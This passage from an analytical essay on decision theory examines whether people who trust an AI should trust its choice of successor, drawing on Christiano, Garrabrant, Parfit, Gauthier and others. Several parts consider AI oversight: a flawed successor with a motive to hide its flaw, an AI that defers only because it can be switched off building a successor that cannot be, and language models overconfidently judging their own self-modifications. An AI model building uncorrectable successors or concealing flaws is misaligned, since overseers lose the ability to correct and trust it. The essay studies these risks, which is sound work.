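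How opaque Son of X is depends on X. If X is reflectively stable, as a UDT agent is in the puzzles described earlier, there is no second agent to understand.

Son of CDT is less transparent, but CDT's formula for comparing successors gives the outline of the successor's design, which is LDT with a cutoff as long as the fairness assumption holds. This description is only as clear as LDT, which has no settled method for working out what would follow if an algorithm's output were different. Arbital lists two partial methods. One adds logical facts to a causal graph, and may not represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. The other uses formal proofs, and gives strange answers in some unusual cases.

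The gap is larger for bargaining. Arbital's rule for responding to unfair offers is informal, and nobody had derived it from more basic principles when the entry was written. Someone who knows everything about Son of CDT's cutoff may therefore still not know how it would split $10 with another agent of its kind.

Working out what a human being would become would be even harder. A person who decides partly by calculation and partly by habit has no formula for ranking possible replacements, so we couldn't derive the replacement's design from one. The person might also rank the replacements differently on different days.

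A successful derivation answers much of Garrabrant's first complaint. Once someone has worked out which agent X would build, they can study that agent directly rather than as "whatever X would become". They can then ask whether there is any good reason to choose the way it does.

### The argument from lack of motivation

Garrabrant's second complaint is that there probably isn't as much to be said for it as for X. His reasoning can be set out like this:

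1. Someone who favours X on philosophical grounds has reasons to favour X's way of choosing.
2. If X isn't reflectively stable, Son of X chooses in a different way.
3. So the reasons to favour X's way of choosing may not be reasons to favour Son of X's.
4. The description "what X would become" supplies no other reasons to favour Son of X's way of choosing.
5. So one probably has weaker philosophical reasons to like Son of X than to like X.

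He adds that important concepts tend to get short names, so anyone with a good reason to like this agent would probably call it something other than Son of X. This is weak evidence, since people often have a good idea before they have a good name for it. But it suggests that interest in these agents usually comes from interest in their parents.

Son of CDT illustrates the third premise. The argument for CDT is that the contents of the boxes are already fixed, and this counts against Son of CDT whenever it takes one box, although a two-boxer may still be glad to have built it. A one-boxer will object whenever it takes both boxes.

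The cutoff makes matters worse, since it treats some predictions as exceptions merely because of when the handover happened. Arbital compares this to a theory of knowledge that tells people to weigh the evidence on every subject except those involving Fred from accounting, where they should believe whatever Fred says. According to Arbital, a defender of CDT has to study how to decide rationally and, as a separate subject, which complicated and irrational procedure a rational agent would force on its future self, while a defender of LDT needs only one theory for both.

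A decision theory may be simple and recommend itself, yet still be bad at making decisions. Arbital's example is "Alphabetical Decision Theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. Offered a choice among itself, Causal Decision Theory and Logical Decision Theory, it picks itself, so it is reflectively stable.

### A good chooser's recommendation

The fourth premise is open to challenge. If X is good at choosing, then X's choice of this successor from all the available agents seems to be a reason to think well of the successor.

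X's choice provides the same kind of reason as expert advice. Suppose X picks the better of two designs nine times in ten, and an onlooker who thinks each is equally likely to be better learns that X picked the first. The onlooker should now be 90% confident that the first is better, even without knowing anything about either design. But X's choice is a substitute for reasons the onlooker lacks, so it no longer carries any weight if the onlooker studies both designs and finds conclusive reasons to prefer one of them.

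This kind of reason depends on what X is good at and what it was trying to do. X may be good at choosing between boxes but bad at choosing between agents, because choosing an agent requires predicting how it will behave in situations X has never met. X and the onlooker also have to mean the same thing by "better". A CDT parent's choice shows that the successor did well in a causal calculation made at the time of the handover. That should be a stronger reason for trust to someone who accepts such calculations than to someone who thinks they leave out what matters. The alphabetical theory's choice of itself is worthless for the same reason that its other choices are.

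Advice can be enough for someone deciding whether to let a successor take over, but it doesn't give a theorist the explanation Garrabrant was looking for. A student who hears from a reliable mathematician that a theorem is true has good reason to believe it, but still doesn't know why it is true. Similarly, learning that X chose an agent may give someone good reason to expect the agent to do well by X's standards, but it doesn't explain what is rational about the way the agent chooses. Garrabrant's fourth premise is right about explanatory reasons, but too strong if it covers every kind of reason.

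### How much the complaints claim

Together, the complaints make a good case that Son of X is a poor subject for theory, but they don't by themselves show that building X is dangerous. An agent can be hard to understand, have no philosophical argument in its favour, and still do what its builders hoped. Showing danger requires a further premise, for instance that X is likely to choose its successor badly, or that X's standards differ from ours in high-stakes cases.

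One participant in the discussion about starting a superintelligent AI as a CDT agent accepted the complaint about opacity, granting that Son of CDT will not usually have a simple description. The best program for it to run depends on the details of the world, including whether other agents have a grudge against particular programs. The participant still recommended building the CDT agent and letting it work out the successor's design.

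Soares and Fallenstein come closer to a claim about danger. They argue that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, its impact depends entirely on whether the original agent reasoned correctly about the modifications. But that is a reason to examine how X reasons about successors, which we can do without first working out what Son of X is.

Garrabrant wrote only that thinking about these agents is unsatisfying, and he used the idea himself, arguing that Son of X is closely connected with a form of updatelessness. Christiano agreed that it was unsatisfying but didn't see why this would make building X a problem. He said he wasn't sure whether Garrabrant thought it would, but was replying because other people seemed to believe something similar.

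## The reply: trusting X means trusting its choice of successor

Christiano put his reply to Garrabrant as a series of questions. If we trust X's decisions, shouldn't we trust its decision to replace itself with Son of X? If we don't trust X's decisions, aren't we in trouble anyway? And why should we have to reason about Son of X any more than about everything else X might decide? "We" here are the people who are considering whether to build X. Spelled out as an argument, the questions come to this:

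1. Either we trust X's decisions or we don't.
2. Installing Son of X would be one of X's decisions.
3. If we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to install Son of X.
4. If we don't trust X's decisions, building X is already a mistake, whatever it would turn into.
5. So we can decide whether to build X without studying Son of X.

The participant who recommended starting a superintelligent AI as a CDT agent used the same reasoning. They knew the AI wouldn't remain a CDT agent, but said they would trust the new agent too if the old one had ceded power to it.

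Premise 3 is ambiguous, because "X's decisions" could mean all of X's decisions or most of them. If it means all of them, the premise is true by definition, but then nobody can claim to trust X without some view of how it would choose a successor. If it means most of them, the premise doesn't follow. A company's board can, without contradiction, let the chief executive hire whomever she likes but insist on choosing her successor itself. So Christiano needs some reason to think that an agent we trust in general will also choose its successor well.

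### A successor as one more estimate

Paul Christiano gives a reason in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an undated essay from his AI control blog. The problem in the title is how to build an agent that is willing to modify itself and will very probably still pursue the same goal afterwards, which he describes as a main focus of MIRI's work. Christiano imagines an agent A that shares our values, so that a single utility function U describes both A's preferences and ours. He also assumes that A estimates any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we do.

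Suppose A considers an outcome in which some other agent B exists. B might be a machine that A could design, or A itself after it has learned more. A can estimate how good that outcome is likely to be, measured by U, just as it estimates other quantities. If A estimates as well as we do, it won't overrate or underrate B in any way we could predict, so it will give B's existence the right weight when it decides what to do. On this view, A needs to be good at reasoning under logical uncertainty and doesn't need a special rule about successors. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one hasn't yet computed, which often include what a complicated program will do.

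Say the present situation is worth 40 to A, a good successor would make it worth 100, and a bad one would make it worth −1,000. If A is 95% confident that its design is good, the expected value of building it is

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 45

which is more than 40, so A builds it. If A is only 93% confident, the expected value is 0.93 × 100 + 0.07 × (−1,000) = 23, and A leaves things as they are. The break-even point is about 94.5%. Nobody had to give A a rule about being careful with self-modification. It is careful because it knows how much a bad successor would cost.

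Christiano therefore doesn't take seriously the worry that such an AI would be careless. If it has accurate beliefs and our values, it will trade reliability against speed as we would want. A different worry is that the AI may be right to hold back, and may then lose ground to competitors who let their systems' values drift. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, challenges the usual assumption that, because greater capability helps with almost any goal, an AI able to improve itself would do so. An agent that is 93% confident is a simple example of one that wouldn't, since it wants a good successor but isn't sure enough of getting one. Christiano answers the worry about competitors by arguing that a human-level AI could also do the engineering needed to make its designs more reliable. People could do some of that work in advance, but he doubts the head start would be worth much.

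He also expects AIs to have ordinary ways of finding out whether a change has worked. An earlier version of a system can watch a later one operate, for instance. Suppose A keeps the power to shut B down, and has a 90% chance of catching a bad B early enough for the result to be 30 instead of −1,000. At 93% confidence, building B is now worth

0.93 × 100 + 0.07 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−1,000)) ≈ 88

so A goes ahead. At this level of confidence, even a 24% chance of catching a bad successor would be enough. The chance might be lower still if the flaw gives the successor a motive to hide it. Christiano agrees that errors of this sort are the biggest concern, but thinks they are probably much easier to avoid than bugs in general. To go unnoticed, the error would have to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it was trying to achieve.

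But supervision is no use for some successors. A successor built to one-box won't get the million if its maker can overrule it, for the same reason that the deputy in the counterfactual mugging brought its maker nothing.

The essay's argument also depends on how A's judgement compares with ours. If A judges successors as well as we do, we gain nothing by judging them ourselves, but we might all be bad at it. Demski and Garrabrant describe building a successor as a special kind of principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone else to act on one's behalf. Here the successor is much more intelligent than the agent that builds it. If nobody can judge such a successor well, the best decision may be not to build it. A will reach that decision only if it knows how unreliable its judgement of successors is.

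### What trusting X has to include

Someone who says they trust an agent might mean that it wants what they want, that its confidence matches its record, that it is good at a certain kind of decision, or just that things tend to go well when it decides. An agent can deserve one of these kinds of trust without deserving the others.

Suppose X's beliefs are perfectly accurate, but it doesn't share our values and is as happy with a bad successor, which we rate at −1,000, as with a good one, which we rate at 100. X then expects 100 from building the successor, so it will build it however likely the design is to be bad. If that chance is 7%, building has an expected value of 23 to us, while leaving things alone is worth 40.

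Suppose X does share our values but is slightly overconfident, and puts the chance of a good successor at 95% when the evidence supports only 93%. X thinks it is exchanging a value of 40 for an expected value of 45, but the true expected value is 23. We can rule this out only if X is well calibrated, which means that the things it considers 95% likely happen about 95% of the time.

An agent can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated about successors. Say X makes 1,000 predictions with 95% confidence. Of these, 990 concern everyday matters, and 945 of them come true. The other ten predict that a successor will turn out well, and only five of those come true. X has been right 95% of the time, so its overall record looks impressive. But if it recommends a successor, there is an even chance that the successor is bad, and the expected value of building it is −450.

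Real systems can be confident about changes to themselves without being good at choosing them. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes language models that revised themselves over many rounds and decided which changes to keep. GPT-4o went through 101 rounds. At 20 of them, a blind judge compared the version the model had adopted with the previous one and could never tell them apart. The judge rated GPT-5.1's changes as harmful more often than helpful. None of the models allowed for chance variation in its own tests, and each treated a single generated conversation as decisive. These models were revising themselves rather than designing more capable successors, and newer models may do better. Still, the experiment gives a reason to test separately how well a system chooses changes to itself.

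Shared values and accurate predictions about successors still aren't enough if X chooses by a rule that we reject. In Christiano's essay, A estimates the expected value of U "conditioned on this outcome", where the outcome includes B. An EDT agent would choose by that number, but a CDT agent can estimate it accurately and still choose by a different one. For example, the CDT parent that faces a 6am scan builds a child with a cutoff, although it knows that such children collect less money than full LDT children do. It wants money just as its builders do, and none of its predictions are wrong. Its builders will think it chose the wrong child if they are one-boxers and the right one if they are two-boxers.

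So premise 3 requires that X share our values, be accurate about successors in particular, and choose by a rule we accept. It isn't enough that X expects good results by its own standards, since an agent with terrible values expects that too. If X meets these conditions, we should leave the decision to it, even though the successor might still turn out badly through bad luck. Whether a good decision to build an agent also justifies everything the agent goes on to do is a further question.

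The same applies to the formal notion of trust in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), where an earlier agent trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the later one. An agent that cares only about paperclips may trust its paperclip-making successor completely, but this gives everyone else no reason to trust either of them.

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano recommends a more modest kind of trust. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgements much as it treats those of a wise peer, as evidence that new considerations can outweigh. Someone who learns that they gave a claim a 49% chance, and also that the claim is true, should believe it, however much they respect their earlier opinion. People trust themselves, so far as they do, because they have seen themselves turn out to be right. By this standard,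 the best evidence for trusting X to choose a successor would be its record in choosing successors. If X is about to build its first successor, it has no such record, so we would have to rely on tests or on its record in decisions we think are similar.

### When we only partly trust X

Premise 4 is plausible if X has bad values or makes bad decisions about everything. But X may be good enough for most purposes and still have a flaw that becomes serious when X replaces itself.

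Suppose the agent that says 95% when it should say 93% faces an everyday choice between doing nothing, which is worth 40, and trying something that is worth 42 if it works and 30 if it doesn't. The agent calculates that trying is worth 41.4, and the correct figure is 41.16. Both are above 40, so the error does no harm. When the agent chooses a successor in the earlier example, the same error leads it to give up 40 for an expected value of 23. Everyday mistakes are also easier to correct, because X or its owners can see what happened and adjust. After a full handover, there may be nobody left who can correct the successor, and if it has the same flaw, it may pass the flaw on to whatever it builds.

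For this reason, approval of X may not carry over to what X becomes. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) discusses AI systems that revise the process by which they improve themselves. The revised process may have different preferences or accept changes that the old one would have rejected. If it then selects future successors, researchers have to recheck any guarantees they established for the old process. Christiano could reply that a trustworthy X would do this checking itself. But people who trust X with most decisions and have doubts about this one can't give that reply.

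These people could also build X and prevent it from replacing itself, an option that premise 4 leaves out. Yudkowsky has suggested that developers could plausibly get away with using a CDT agent for a limited task if it considered only things close to it in space, time and probability, lacked general superintelligence, and could not modify itself freely. To choose such restrictions sensibly, the developers need some idea of what the agent would do without them, including what it would turn into.

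Yudkowsky gave this as a reason to understand LDT before building even a restricted CDT agent. He argued that anyone who writes the most sophisticated program they can won't be clever enough to debug it, so people should understand a theory one step more sophisticated than the one they use. He compared this to choosing between two methods of sorting a list. He would trust a programmer who understood both and picked the simpler one because it was easier to debug. He would trust someone less if they picked it because they thought it was the best method they could grasp.

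Christiano has a different way to keep X's flaws from becoming permanent. He has written that many decision theories and priors are reflectively consistent, so an agent that starts with a wrong one may never abandon it on its own. He would build an agent that defers to people, so that they don't have to get these right at the start. The agent might use a poor decision theory in the short term, but people could correct it later. He thinks a wide range of behaviour is good enough to begin with, such as asking users what to do and not manipulating them, and that an agent starting anywhere in that range would eventually reach the right behaviour.

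For this to work, X has to build a successor that also defers to people. X has a reason to do that if it defers because it values human correction, but if it defers only because its owners can switch it off, it has a reason to build a successor they can't switch off. The builders have to know why X defers, and they can't learn that just by watching it follow instructions. But why X defers is still a question about X, which supports Christiano's view that X is the right agent to study.

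### Whether an AI can repair its own standards of reasoning

Christiano's essay also discusses an objection he summarises as "Standards of reasoning can't be outsourced". When people design an AI, they specify, at least implicitly, what kinds of reasoning it will count as valid. If they leave out a pattern of reasoning that humans accept, the AI will regard that pattern as a mistake and design successors that reject it too, so the omission could become permanent. The resulting system might reason effectively about most things but be unable to reason about its own behaviour.

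Christiano is sceptical, because an effective reasoner trying to make accurate predictions will tend to adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them. For example, an AI that lacks multiplication and has to predict how many tiles will cover a floor will make better predictions once it learns to multiply, so it has the same kind of reason to accept multiplication as to accept a law of physics. Christiano thinks humans may have acquired their own standards of reasoning this way. Mathematicians and logicians have argued over rules of reasoning and developed them to fit the facts. Even if evolution wired some of the rules into human brains, natural selection doesn't itself reason logically. He grants that it may be unclear how a system learns to treat a pattern of reasoning as evidence, but suspects that researchers will have to solve this problem before they can build a human-level reasoner.

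This is a good answer for standards that affect predictions, but a rule for choosing between acts may not affect them. Suppose a CDT agent faces Newcomb's problem every day, against a perfect predictor that made all its forecasts before the agent could influence them. Each morning, the agent predicts that it will take both boxes and find $1,000, and it is always right. It can also correctly predict that it will find $1 million on any day when it takes one box. But it thinks the million would have been there anyway, and that it would have had $1,000 more if it had taken both. A one-boxer disagrees about what would have happened, and neither can check, because the agent makes only one choice each day. Since none of the CDT agent's predictions fail, accurate prediction gives it no reason to change its decision theory.

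One LessWrong commenter argued that decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, so there is no reason to expect all sufficiently intelligent agents to end up with the same one. For example, CDT agents and EDT agents seem to turn themselves into different successors. Another commenter thought this was exaggerated, because agents converge a lot on matters such as cooperating with their copies. They added that factual beliefs don't always converge either, since an agent that gives something zero probability will never come to believe it. But they accepted that agents don't converge completely on decision theory, because Son of CDT won't cooperate with copies beyond its causal boundary.

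If the first commenter is even partly right, Christiano has answered the objection for arithmetic and science but not for decision theory. An AI that starts with CDT could become an excellent scientist and still pass on the cutoff to every successor it builds. To prevent that, Christiano would have to rely on the AI deferring to people, and on those people knowing what to tell it.

### How urgent the problem is

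Christiano concluded that decision theory is much less pressing than other problems in building AI. His main examples were aligned search and aligned induction, that is, getting an AI to look for solutions and to generalise from limited data without acquiring aims that its builders don't share. He thought these problems were far more likely to be fatal by default, that researchers could make progress on them, and that both MIRI's approach and his own would need solutions to them. Progress on decision theory didn't seem to make them easier.

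He was also working on AI that carries out limited tasks or takes individual actions that its users would approve of. He thought there was a reasonably good chance that understanding such systems better would make problems like decision theory obsolete. Before researchers did more work on decision theory, he wanted them to spell out what a simple system of this kind would get wrong if it used CDT.

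Christiano conceded that using a poor decision theory in the short term would do some harm. He saw this as part of a longer debate with Wei Dai, the originator of UDT, about how urgent philosophical problems are. He tentatively thought that philosophical mistakes would do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", roughly a century measured by the amount of thinking done. These included bargaining badly and misjudging how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of speed. He thought MIRI's level of interest in these questions made sense only for someone who believed that decisions about AI would commit us for the long term.

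Some supporters of MIRI's programme give another reason for the research, which the dilemma doesn't address. They think the strange advice of CDT and EDT points to a gap in our understanding of decision-making, and this worries them more than the chance that somebody will build CDT into an AI. Filling the gap might help researchers understand many kinds of AI, including ones that never build a successor.

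In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) claims that a good long-term future requires people to get many hard philosophical questions right. They could answer the questions before building AI, or understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it into an AI. An AI might learn to do philosophy from humans, or everyone might agree to halt technological progress after AI arrives and spend thousands of years thinking. Or people might build AIs that accept correction, and rely on enough users caring about philosophy to get the answers eventually. Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong on any of these routes.

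Christiano's approach is closest to the last of them, which is also the one Rohin Shah was most optimistic about when he reviewed Dai's argument for a newsletter. Shah asked why people couldn't first build an AI that accepts correction and then solve the philosophical problems with its help, which ought to be easier than solving them now. Dai replied that AI might speed up technology much more than philosophy. Philosophers have no test comparable to an engineer's experiments, so people might not be able to tell whether an AI was helping them or leading them astray. Shah pointed out that AIs can learn from a great deal of philosophical writing, and that they may have philosophical abilities similar to ours if developers produce them in roughly the way that humans developed. Dai agreed that this could happen but said it would be risky to count on it, because nobody understands how humans acquired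 those abilities. Shah called this a strong argument for Dai's position, though he remained optimistic overall.

Yudkowsky had raised a similar difficulty in 2012. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would solve them, and that anyone who did know could probably find the answer with very little computing power. Builders therefore couldn't rely on an AI to answer a philosophical question that they had no idea how to answer themselves. If Yudkowsky is right, letting X choose a decision theory is riskier than giving it an engineering problem, because X's builders don't know how to check the result.

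Dai would still like an AI to do philosophy before it commits to any decision theory, since any theory people devise now might be flawed. But he sees a serious risk that the AI would do the philosophy badly. He worries less that it would settle on CDT or Son of CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake. For example, it might spend too long simulating a rival, which would give the rival a reason to commit to accepting only deals in its own favour.

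## Whether a good reason to build an agent justifies what it then does

Suppose Christiano is right that people who trust X should let it choose its own successor. They may still object to some of what the successor does. Whether they can consistently do both depends on a principle that philosophers have argued about since the 1970s:

*If it is rational for an agent to make itself disposed to do A, then it is rational for the agent to do A when the occasion comes.*

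A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. In a machine, it might be a few lines of code. A CDT agent that expects a predictor to read its code has a good causal reason to dispose itself to take one box. If the principle is true, taking one box is then rational too, and CDT is wrong about it. Otherwise, someone can have an excellent reason to install Son of X and still be right to condemn some of what it does.

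### A threat worth making but not worth carrying out

Threats are a harder test of the principle than Newcomb's problem, because the one-boxer ends up rich. Suppose X owns something worth $10,000, and a rival will certainly steal it unless something deters him. X can hand over to a successor programmed to retaliate against any theft. Retaliating would cost a further $100,000 and recover nothing. The rival can read the successor's code, and there is a 99% chance that the prospect of retaliation deters him. Nobody else will ever hear about it, so the successor has no reputation to protect.

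Before the handover, X compares two figures:

EU(no threat) = −$10,000

EU(threat) = 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × (−$110,000) = −$1,100

Building the threatener saves X $8,900 on average, and would be worth doing as long as the chance of failure was below one in eleven. If the rival steals anyway, the successor can retaliate, for a total loss of $110,000, or do nothing, for a total loss of $10,000. Retaliating then costs $100,000 more, but it is what X built the successor to do.

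X would rather build a bluffer that threatens and then does nothing. If a bluffer deterred the rival more than 89% of the time, it would lose less on average than the agent that would really retaliate. But a rival who reads the code carefully will see through a bluff, so X can deter that rival only by building an agent disposed to retaliate.

### Rational irrationality

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that cases like this refute the principle. He imagines that a robber breaks into his house and will start shooting his children unless he opens the safe within five minutes. The police need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. If Parfit opens the safe, the robber may well kill the whole family, because they could identify his car. If Parfit refuses, the robber will probably kill one child to show that he is serious. So Parfit swallows a drug that makes him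 very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. Threats no longer work on Parfit, so the robber's best option is to run.

Parfit calls the case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about such tactics in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Parfit argues that, on any plausible theory, taking the drug is rational but the acts done under its influence are not. He calls this "rational irrationality". It would also be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is in the house. So the principle fails even if we apply it only to dispositions worth both acquiring and keeping.

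The crazy behaviour might itself be useful, since it convinces the robber, so *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) changes the case to rule this out. The robber now sees Parfit take the drug and knows what it does, so nothing Parfit does afterwards has any further effect on the robber. Under the drug's influence, Parfit burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This does him no good, and it is very hard to call it rational merely because it results from a useful state of mind.

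In another of Parfit's cases, the agent also changes its beliefs about what is rational. Two people who can't deceive each other share an island. One has a bomb and is disposed to carry out any threat he makes, which lets him enslave the other. The slave makes himself someone who always ignores threats, which requires him to believe that ignoring them is always rational. This frees him, because threatening him has become pointless. Then the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave gives him a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks that acquiring the belief was rational, but that the belief is false and the refusal was irrational.

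His argument for this also applies to decision theories. If CDT is true, one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is a mistake, even when the agent had good reason under CDT to become a one-boxer. If CDT is false, its support for becoming a one-boxer can't show that one-boxing is rational. Either way, one-boxing needs a separate justification. This supports Garrabrant's complaint that successors lack a philosophical motivation of their own.

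But Parfit doesn't count it against a theory that its followers should stop believing it. He says we may hope that followers of the best theory should keep believing it, but we can't assume that the truth is so simple. If he is right, defenders of CDT can live with Arbital's complaint that they need a second theory for choosing successors. They must also accept that an agent sometimes can't avoid being irrational. In the threat example, X makes a mistake if it doesn't build the threatener, and if it does, its successor has a 1% chance of making one.

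### Gauthier's defence of the principle

David Gauthier thought that a theory of rationality was wrong if its followers needed to become irrational to achieve their aims. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he defended constrained maximisation, the disposition to keep mutually beneficial agreements with people who are disposed to do the same, even when breaking one would bring a greater benefit. Other people can partly detect this disposition, so they make agreements with a constrained maximiser that they wouldn't make with someone who breaks promises whenever it is advantageous. Gauthier concluded that keeping the agreements is rational because it is rational to be disposed to keep them.

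Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates the problem with two farmers. One has crops to harvest next week and the other a week later. After the harvest, the first farmer will sell his farm and move to Florida, so he needn't worry about his reputation. In a similar case, Gauthier later values harvesting alone at 5 for the first farmer, exchanging help at 8, and taking help without returning it at 10. Once his neighbour has helped him, he does best to give nothing back. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so the farmer gets 5 instead of the 8 he would get if he were the sort of person who returned help.

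Parfit thinks the farmer should make himself someone who returns help, even though returning it will be irrational. Gauthier replies that this relies on a false analogy between actions and beliefs. A belief can be useful but false, because its truth doesn't depend on how the believer came to hold it. Gauthier denies that a single action has to meet a similar independent standard. For him, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the opportunities it opens up and the acts it leads to. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

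They therefore disagree about whether a single act has its own standard of rationality. Gauthier admits that his opponent's position is consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, which his own account avoids. Parfit answers that the same argument would let us call crazy reasoning rational whenever somebody rewarded it. Nobody thinks this would improve our theory of reasoning, so it isn't clear why avoiding self-defeat should count for so much in a theory of action.

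Gauthier had once applied his view to nuclear deterrence. He wrote that an agent whose threat has failed should carry it out, because the expected value of making the threat depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit's response is "So what?" He argues that her willingness was useful before the threat failed, but that this gives her no reason to act on it now. David Lewis had also rejected Gauthier's inference, arguing that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it.

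By 1994, Gauthier had withdrawn this defence of deterrence. Under his new test, an agent may act on a commitment only if doing so will leave it better off than if it had never made the commitment. The farmer passes, because he gets 8 instead of 5. The threatener fails, because it loses $110,000 if it retaliates and would have lost only $10,000 if it had never made the threat. Gauthier also holds that a rational agent can't sincerely intend an act that it expects to be irrational. The threatener therefore can't make the threat, and the rival robs it.

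The new test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose the exchange of help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0. On average it is worth 6.4, still more than 5. But if he is unlucky, returning the help will leave him worse off than if he had promised nothing, so he can sincerely promise only to help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 8 on average to the neighbour, who can get 9 by working alone and so declines.

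Gauthier recovers some of these cases by letting an agent commit itself to a policy and compare the results with having no policy. Suppose the successor faces 100 rivals like ours, threatens them all, and deters 99. If it retaliates against the one who steals, it loses $110,000 in total, compared with $1,000,000 without the policy, so it may retaliate. But Gauthier rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would cost more to carry out than the whole policy could ever gain. If retaliation cost $50 million and the threat failed once in 10,000 times, making the threat would still be better on average than losing $10,000. But a rational agent couldn't make it, because carrying it out would never pass the test. Gauthier concedes that on any account of reasons, what looked best beforehand will sometimes not look best afterwards.

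The appeal to policies is vulnerable to another of Parfit's objections, which he made to an earlier statement of Gauthier's revised view. Suppose that ignoring threats once saved the islander's life, and that a rescue party has just landed. Refusing to hand over the coconut will still kill him, and Parfit can't see why a past benefit should give him a reason to refuse. In the same way, the 99 rivals stay deterred whether or not the successor retaliates against the remaining one. If more rivals were watching, it would have a reason to retaliate, but only an ordinary causal one.

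Gauthier ties the rationality of a disposition to the rationality of acting on it by limiting what a rational agent can sincerely intend. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that writes its successor's code. X can build a successor that threatens to retaliate without itself intending to retaliate or believing that retaliating would be rational. It only has to write the program, just as the man in the robbery case only has to swallow the drug. So even if Gauthier is right about human intentions, X can still build a successor whose acts fail his test.

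### The toxin puzzle

The difference between forming an intention and installing one is central to the puzzle in Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You can keep the money without drinking the toxin.

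If you plan to change your mind after forming the intention, you don't really intend to drink. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or hiring a killer to shoot you if you don't drink. Kavka concludes that you will find it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to earn the money. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, and you have no reason to drink because you get the million dollars just for intending to.

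Kavka had described a similar conflict in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), where the intention was conditional. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a defender of the principle can hope to avoid the awkward act. In the toxin case, the agent always has to decide that afternoon whether to drink.

Gauthier would drink the toxin. He thinks the million would be worth a night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into your mouth, if that were the only way to convince the billionaire. Simply making up your mind to drink would get you the money without the night on the couch. Drinking also passes his 1994 test, because if a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, someone who intends to drink and does so is $990,000 better off than someone who never formed the intention.

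The couch example shows that having the intention to drink is worth a day's illness, which Kavka never denied. It doesn't show that drinking achieves anything once the money is in the bank. Parfit makes the general point in his reply to Gauthier's defence of deterrence, where he argues that a useful policy needs the disposition, and that the acts resulting from it may be only unwelcome side effects. If the billionaire allowed it, X would be right to rewrite itself before midnight as an agent with a fixed intention to drink, even though its successor would then make itself ill for nothing.

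A successor would do even better if its intention vanished at one minute past midnight, provided the scanner couldn't detect the planned change. Parfit uses such temporary dispositions against Gauthier's defence of promise-keeping. An agent may benefit from being trustworthy while making an agreement and from no longer being trustworthy when the time comes to keep it. If an act is rational only when the disposition behind it is still useful, breaking a promise will often be rational. If it is enough that the disposition was useful in the past, the islander should act on his, even though he will die for a coconut.

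### Separate verdicts on acts and character

The philosopher William MacAskill has defended a version of CDT he calls global, which assesses anything by its effects, including an agent's character as well as its acts. On this view, defecting against your twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. In the threat example, building the threatener is right and the threatener is the right sort of successor, but retaliating is wrong. These verdicts don't conflict, because they concern different alternatives at different times.

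Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related objection to judging acts by how well such agents fare. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent that sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the box with the million. An agent that sees an empty box gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the empty one. Two-boxers do better in either situation. One-boxers do better only if we also count their greater chance of finding the million.

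Schwarz grants that an engineer who wants to build an agent with a successful life should take this into account. But which agent the engineer should build depends on the environment, since somebody might punish agents that follow functional decision theory. Schwarz also describes a case in which these agents do badly even though nobody punishes them. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father followed functional decision theory and faced the same choice. If following the theory meant not having children, the man might never have existed. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so following the theory means having children, and agents who follow it lead worse lives than those who follow causal decision theory.

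Schwarz would rather give an agent different desires than a different decision theory. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer suffering to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. X could likewise build its threatener by giving the successor a desire for revenge worth $150,000. After a theft, retaliating would be worth −$110,000 + $150,000 = $40,000 to the successor, and doing nothing would be worth −$10,000. Retaliating is then rational by the successor's standards, but by X's standards it still wastes $100,000. The principle assumes that the agent that acquires the disposition and the agent that acts on it want the same things, but a successor may not want what X wanted.

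An agent's best act can differ from the act its best plan calls for, even if its desires never change. Arif Ahmed uses the case Newcomb Insurance to argue against causal decision theory (CDT), and *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends the theory against it. The agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box, which is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

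| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
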